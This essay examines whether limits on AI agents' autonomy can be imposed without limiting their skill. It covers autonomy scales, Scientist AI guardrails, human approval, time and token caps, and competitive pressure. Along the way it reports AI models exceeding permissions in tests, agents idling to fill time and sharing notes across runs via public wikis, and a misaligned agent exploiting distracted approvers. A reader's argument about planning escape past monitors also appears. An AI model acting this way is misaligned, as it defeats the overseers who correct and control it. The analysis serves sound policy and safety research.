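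Formal approval may also involve little judgement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. When the survey asked what would persuade developers to grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliable work and 59% mentioned actions that were limited, visible or reversible. A count of approvals leaves out these kinds of control, which developers evidently care about.

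### Autonomy levels as a ceiling

Of the five tests for a ceiling measure, autonomy levels do best on being easy for lawmakers to understand. People can easily see the difference between software that drafts an email and software that sends it. A law would still have to name its scale and define each level, because the grades given to one coding agent differ so widely.

The levels are ordered but have no unit. L4 allows more independence than L3, but nobody can say how much more, or whether the step is as large as the one from L1 to L2. An average of several levels would therefore mean little, as would a doubling time. A regulator could tighten a 40-hour limit to 30 hours, but tightening a limit set at L4 would mean lowering it to L3 and banning every L4 agent.

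A higher level of autonomy isn't always more dangerous either. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. Anthropic found a similar mismatch in real use when it had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Watching an inbox for urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but it's plausible that autonomy and risk don't always rise together.

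The link between autonomy and danger may be stronger within one kind of work. Baumann and colleagues found that code written entirely by agents introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. People may give agents different kinds of projects from those they code themselves, so reduced human involvement may not be the whole cause. Even so, a ceiling on autonomy makes more sense for a specific activity, such as AI research, than for all uses of AI.

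A regulator could learn part of an agent's autonomy level before release by inspecting its code and default permissions, but the rest depends on what users do later. A certificate could set a maximum level that users can't exceed, but it would need renewal whenever the agent changed significantly, and Anthropic describes its coding agent's efficiency as improving daily. The certificate would also have to cover the developer's own use before release.

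Feng and colleagues' definition contains a loophole, because the "user" can be another AI agent. A company could have one agent approve another's work and call the arrangement L4, with no person involved. A law could require human approval, but it would still have to specify how much work one approval can cover. Feng and colleagues make a related point about company safety rules, which often focus on whether an agent can do something dangerous alone. If an L4 agent needs only one click of approval to earn money for itself, it is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

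These scales describe what people do, so better AI won't exhaust them the way it exhausts a set of test questions. Zheng and colleagues left benchmarks and model details out of their levels for this reason. But the levels become less informative as agents take on longer jobs, because an agent that needs approval once an hour and one that needs it once a month can both be L4.

A rule could add a numerical limit, such as the maximum number of actions an agent may take between human decisions. Developers can already count these actions, and Anthropic found about ten per prompt. The rule would need to define "action" carefully, because an agent can write one program that does a hundred things and run it as a single action.

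## Whether autonomy can be limited without limiting skill

A limit on granted autonomy could in principle leave skill alone. A model could become better than any chemist at predicting reactions and still have to wait for a chemist to approve each experiment. Society would then keep most of the benefits that a capability ceiling gives up. The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. Developers can choose how independent a system is without changing how skilled it is.
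2. Outsiders can check that operators keep to the limit.
3. AI could cause a catastrophe only by acting for a long time without supervision.
4. Companies and countries would keep to the limit even when breaking it paid.

### Three designs for skill without independence

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a paper by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, makes the most modest proposal. It would allow agents that plan and use tools, but not systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. The researchers collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys and news reports, then judged how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Language models make mistakes at every level of autonomy. When a model chooses its own tools, it can mistakenly choose the wrong one, and when it works through many steps, its mistakes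 compound. For some values, more autonomy has both benefits and harms, since a more autonomous agent gives more help but also replaces more workers.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous systems have a better balance of benefit and risk. They base this on a reasoned classification and do not measure harm. Their boundary is also hard to apply because most agents can already write and run code. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues graded in 2025 could run arbitrary code, so the rule would be only as strict as the constraints around the agent.

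Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should build tools that lack at least one of them. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive.

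Aguirre's proposal is much more robust when developers give up generality than when they give up autonomy, because autonomy is easier to restore. A few lines of code may be enough to add autonomy to a model that is already general and intelligent, but nobody can turn a self-driving car into a general researcher by changing its settings.

The most ambitious design is "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system for understanding the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A biologist could ask whether a compound would kill a certain bacterium, get a probability with reasons, and then ask which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations.

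Developers would train the system to explain data, with no reward for what happens after it answers. The training objective has a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities. They expect the opposite from agents trained on rewards, which may get better at deception or at tampering with the reward. A prediction can also influence the event it predicts, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, developers would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect.

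Scientist AI would have three uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action *a* causes harm and allow the action only if

P(harm | *a*, context) < τ

where τ is the highest risk people will accept. The right value of τ depends on how many actions the agent takes. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each just below the threshold, would have about a 31% chance of causing harm within a year, if the risks were independent.

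The argument for building such a system is precautionary. Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI agents, but the loss could be permanent, and in surveys many machine-learning researchers have put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%. Bengio and colleagues think AI can deliver many of its scientific benefits without that risk. But their paper is a research plan, so it can't show that a Scientist AI would match the agents that companies already sell.

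### Is independence a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy can be limited without limiting its skill. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a much weaker one can run unattended if its job is simple. ExxonMobil's reviewers apply this principle when they give a system less permission than it could handle, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

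The objection is that permission to work alone is little use to a system that can't finish the work. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as AI improves, and *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Autonomy can still be limited without limiting skill, because an operator can give a capable system much less independence than it could handle. Giving a system more independence than it can handle isn't useful. As a system's skill grows under a limit on autonomy, so does the independence it could have if somebody removed the limit.

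METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that good scaffolds are neither scarce nor hard to build. If they were, a government might control them as it controls specialized equipment. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets a model take an action, read the result and repeat. In a more elaborate one, Triframe, an adviser plans each step, several copies of the model suggest actions and several more rate them. METR compared both with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

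The commercial tools, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe did in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon.

Part of the reason may be that companies build these tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR tested only two models in this comparison and thinks small changes to the commercial tools might help moderately. Even so, Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of about five hours with a simple loop that any competent programmer can write.

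Removing the model's written reasoning makes a far larger difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on 37 benchmarks, mostly made up of short questions, without letting it write a chain of thought (CoT) first. The best guess for its 50% horizon was 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from eight minutes to an hour. With written reasoning and tools, the same model can complete tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 60 to 160 times the best guess.

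This ratio is rough because the two estimates come from different tasks. The no-CoT estimate also depends on a large assumption. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit a good curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. On the benchmarks that were still hard enough to measure separately, the median horizon was only two or three minutes.

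A developer could therefore greatly reduce a model's autonomous capability by forbidding written reasoning and tools. But that would also reduce its skill, which this kind of limit is supposed to avoid, and hide its reasoning from supervisors. The protection would also weaken over time. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that time horizons without written reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028, and GPT-6 Astra's probably has already. Even adding meaningless text to the prompt, in this case the numbers from 1 to 500, raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

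Whether autonomy can be limited without limiting skill depends largely on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to connect it to tools and can watch for customers who feed each answer back as the next request. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run the model in such a loop, and the company can't stop them.

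A Scientist AI might have the same weakness. A user could ask which action would most likely achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The system would have no goals of its own, but the user and the system together would form an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy block answers that would influence the world in unacceptable ways. That could help if the developer controls both copies, but someone who stole the model could run it without the second copy.

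Developers who want to limit autonomy also have little engineering guidance. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that neither Feng and colleagues nor the related literature systematically describes how to move an agent up or down the autonomy scale.

### Can anyone check the limit?

An inspector can check permissions fairly well. Records can show which tools an agent had, whether it could reach the internet and whether someone clicked "approve" before it deployed its code, but not whether that person understood the code.

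Approval becomes routine partly because bad actions are rare. If an agent proposes 500 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, its supervisor will see a harmful action about once every 20 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit a distracted approver to gradually gain more freedom. The agent also has to recognize which actions are important enough to need approval.

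A regulator could test the people who approve an AI's actions the way airports test luggage screeners, by inserting fake threats and counting how many they catch. The rule could then require a minimum detection rate and limit approvals per hour to a pace at which people can meet it. This would be much better than requiring a signature, but it works only while people can recognize a harmful action when they look at it carefully. Limiting autonomy alone is meant to let skill keep growing, and the more a model's skill exceeds its supervisor's, the less protection an approval provides.

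Reading the model's reasoning helps only with reasoning that the model writes down. In the discussion of the GPT-6 Astra estimate, one reader argued that even a few minutes' worth of human thought was enough for a model to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking first steps, and that it could repeat this throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes was too little to plan an escape past good monitors if the companies were competent and the model hadn't underperformed in the tests, though neither condition seems safe to assume.

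### Limits on running time

A limit on how long an agent may run before a person reviews its work looks much easier to check, since this takes only a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can keep to a requested duration. It gave agents 222 tasks in areas such as coding, office work and research, and told them to work for the whole of a set period, which ranged from about one minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded how long it worked.

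| Agent | Within 5% of the request | More than 5% over | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 41% | 2.9-fold | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 48% | 1.8-fold | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 34% | 1.2-fold | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. It usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. Changing the scaffold made much less difference than changing the model, so time-keeping seems to depend mainly on the model. The instruction asked for a *full* period and didn't forbid going over, so the results are a better measure of how well a model controls its time than of whether it obeys a limit. Still, an operator who needs a firm limit should use a timer that switches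 the agent off.

GPT-6 Astra didn't always spend its full time on useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs on longer tasks in which it finished on time. In 11, it was still doing useful work near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in the other 14 it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. An inspector who looked only at running times would have counted all 49 as equal amounts of work.

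Even a perfectly enforced time limit doesn't cap the time horizon, because METR measures the horizon by how long a human expert would need. In *AgentTime*, an agent's score on nearly two thirds of the tasks was the same whether it was asked to work for the shortest time or the longest, which was typically 16 times as long. The score was higher at the longest time on only about a quarter of the tasks. A limit that cut running times to a sixteenth would therefore leave many results unchanged, though time did matter for some tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

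The limit would also loosen as hardware improved, since a model that runs twice as fast does twice as much in an hour. A limit on each run would do little if an agent could save its notes before time ran out and let another copy continue from them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation that found agents using an outside signal to learn when their runs would end and public wikis to share information between runs. The agents are believed to have come from OpenAI's internal runs.

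A cap on tokens would at least not loosen as chips get faster. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a cap of 2.5 million tokens lowers success rates in its horizon tests. In a simulated computer network, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that, especially for recent models. A strict cap could therefore hold back the newest systems, even though extra tokens did little for Opus 4.5. But it would do so by making them less capable, so it would limit skill as well as autonomy.

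### Does a catastrophe need long unsupervised action?

Limiting autonomy would probably reduce the risk of some catastrophes. An AI system that escaped human control would have to get access to computers, avoid detection and acquire resources, and a supervisor who reviewed its work every hour would have many chances to interrupt. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons, narrow knowledge and restricted actions among the ways to make agents safer. A system that can plan only a little way ahead would be less able to devise a complex and dangerous plan.

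Supervision gives no protection when the supervisor wants the harmful result. In July 2026 one researcher and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. If strength is measured in bits, halving it from 128 to 64 reduces an attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of 18 billion billion.

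Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find it. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported, and nobody had put it into use. A skilled model with a responsible partner helped the public here. A criminal group or an intelligence agency with the same model could have kept the attack secret until companies relied on HAWK. A rule requiring human approval would not have stopped them, because they would have approved every step.

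Supporters of an autonomy limit can reply that people are slower and easier to deter than software. A hundred human-led attacks need at least some people to plan them, and the police can arrest those people. An autonomy limit therefore makes misuse less frequent than it would be if agents ran attacks by themselves. But it doesn't prevent misuse, and for the worst weapons one successful attack may be enough.

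AI research raises a similar problem. A company could review every experiment its agents proposed and still advance much faster than it could without them. People would make each decision but, at that pace, would have little time to understand what they were building. If the danger is that AI improves faster than safety research, carefully approving each step doesn't remove it.

Advice can also be dangerous even if the system that gives it takes no action. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan could well be to let it act. It can reach this answer without any wish for freedom, and an owner who trusts its other advice may then remove the limit voluntarily.

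Models have also exceeded their permissions in tests, so an operator can't assume an agent will stay under supervision just because its instructions require it.

### Would the limit survive competition?

The best-known argument that autonomy can't be limited without limiting skill comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. He compares "tool AIs", which only give people information, with "agent AIs", which act, and argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are both more useful and more intelligent.

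The first reason is that a process can't go faster than its human steps allow, however fast the AI becomes. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, of which ten are human review. If AI does the other 90 hours' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours with review and nine without. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours with review and less than one hour without. A rival that skips the review is about twice as fast in the first case and 12 times as fast in the second. The disadvantage of obeying the limit therefore grows as skill grows.

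People may also stop adding anything to the machine's work. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did better by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and human work has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings. People who no longer practise a skill also become worse at judging a machine that has it.

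Gwern's claim about intelligence is more surprising. An agent can always behave like a tool by answering questions and doing nothing else. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool, *A* is the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) is how well strategy π performs, then

max V(π) over *A* ≥ max V(π) over *T*

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help. Gwern expects it to be better in practice, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next.

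The inequality is correct, but it allows a tie and doesn't give the size of any gap. V also measures only performance, so it leaves out the risk that makes people want a limit. Bengio and colleagues would reply that choosing a good experiment doesn't require an agent, since a system can calculate which result would be most informative and leave people to run the experiment. That would keep much of the benefit of choosing data, but it would be slower.

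The later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, evidently add a great deal to a model's intelligence. In Kaplan's figures, o3 scored far above GPT-4o on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index despite having almost the same pretraining loss. This counts against another reply, which is that models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a large, fixed body of text and that practice at acting adds relatively little.

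This is a problem for Scientist AI, which would give up reinforcement learning on actions. It is a smaller problem for a limit on granted autonomy, because a company can train a model as an agent and then require human approval when people use it. However, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a company that trained an agent and deployed it as a tool would rely on permissions to restrain a system that training had made more driven.

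Competition within a country is manageable if one rule applies to everyone. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although the autopilot does much of the flying and airlines would save money with one. No airline gains by breaking the rule, because an inspector can see who is in the cockpit. An autonomy limit would have a similar effect on products sold openly. It would be much harder to enforce inside an AI company, where a few employees could give agents more freedom for a week and leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

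The problem is worse between countries. Gwern points to American military drones, where a shortage of human pilots and operational pressure seemed to be turning human control into a formality. A country can't easily tell how much autonomy a rival grants its agents, and the rival could change it within hours. Carlsmith's case for mutual restraint depends on each side being able to verify what the other is doing, and this is among the hardest things to verify from outside.

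### Limiting skill and leaving autonomy free

A government could instead limit skill while letting people run agents as they liked. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues for something close to this. It describes how large language models (LLMs) could supply planning and forecasting to later agents. If governments restricted agents while these models kept improving, the first agents to escape the restriction would be very capable from the start. Since people will build agents anyway, the post suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down the models, so that society meets agents while they are still weak.

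The overhang is plausible. GPT-6 Astra's horizon seems to be at least 60 times as long with written reasoning and tools as without them. If a country allowed only quick answers from its models, anyone who broke the rule would get a similar jump in horizon. A limit on approvals would create a smaller potential jump, because companies would still use and study agents, but it would also grow as the models improved.

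Limiting skill is also easier to enforce than limiting autonomy. Testers can measure a model's skill before release, but inspectors have to keep checking how much autonomy the model has in every deployment. If a model is too weak to do serious damage, publishing its weights or removing its supervisor matters much less.

The time for introducing society to weak agents has largely passed, since the leading models already have time horizons of about a week. Speeding up agent research now would make strong agents more common. A skill limit would also give up scientific benefits that Bengio and colleagues hope to keep. And because a skill limit applies to each agent separately, a government that chose one would need to limit how many agents one operator could run.

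### Where skill and autonomy come apart

An organization that runs a model and controls its tools can limit the autonomy it grants the model without limiting the model's skill. It can let the model solve harder problems every month and still refuse it the power to deploy code, spend money or contact strangers. An outside inspector can verify those restrictions but will learn much less from a record of human approvals. The organization loses this control if the weights are published or stolen. The restrictions also become harder to maintain as the model improves, because human review takes up a growing share of the total time and reviewers understand less of what they approve.

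Autonomous capability is much harder to separate from skill in a general model. A week of software work requires the same abilities as an hour of it, plus the ability to keep track of a long task, and a simple program that calls the model in a loop is enough to put those abilities to use. Developers can shorten the time horizon by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning or by giving it fewer tokens, but this also makes the model worse at supervised work. Narrow systems are the main exception, because a program that predicts protein shapes can be far better than people at that task without being able to do anything else. Scientist AI would be another exception if somebody built it and kept others from making it part of an agent.

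Neither kind of limit on autonomy helps when the answer itself is dangerous. A design for a weapon or a method of breaking widely used encryption can cause harm after the model has stopped running. If companies had already adopted HAWK, a person with the finished attack would have needed no further help from Claude.
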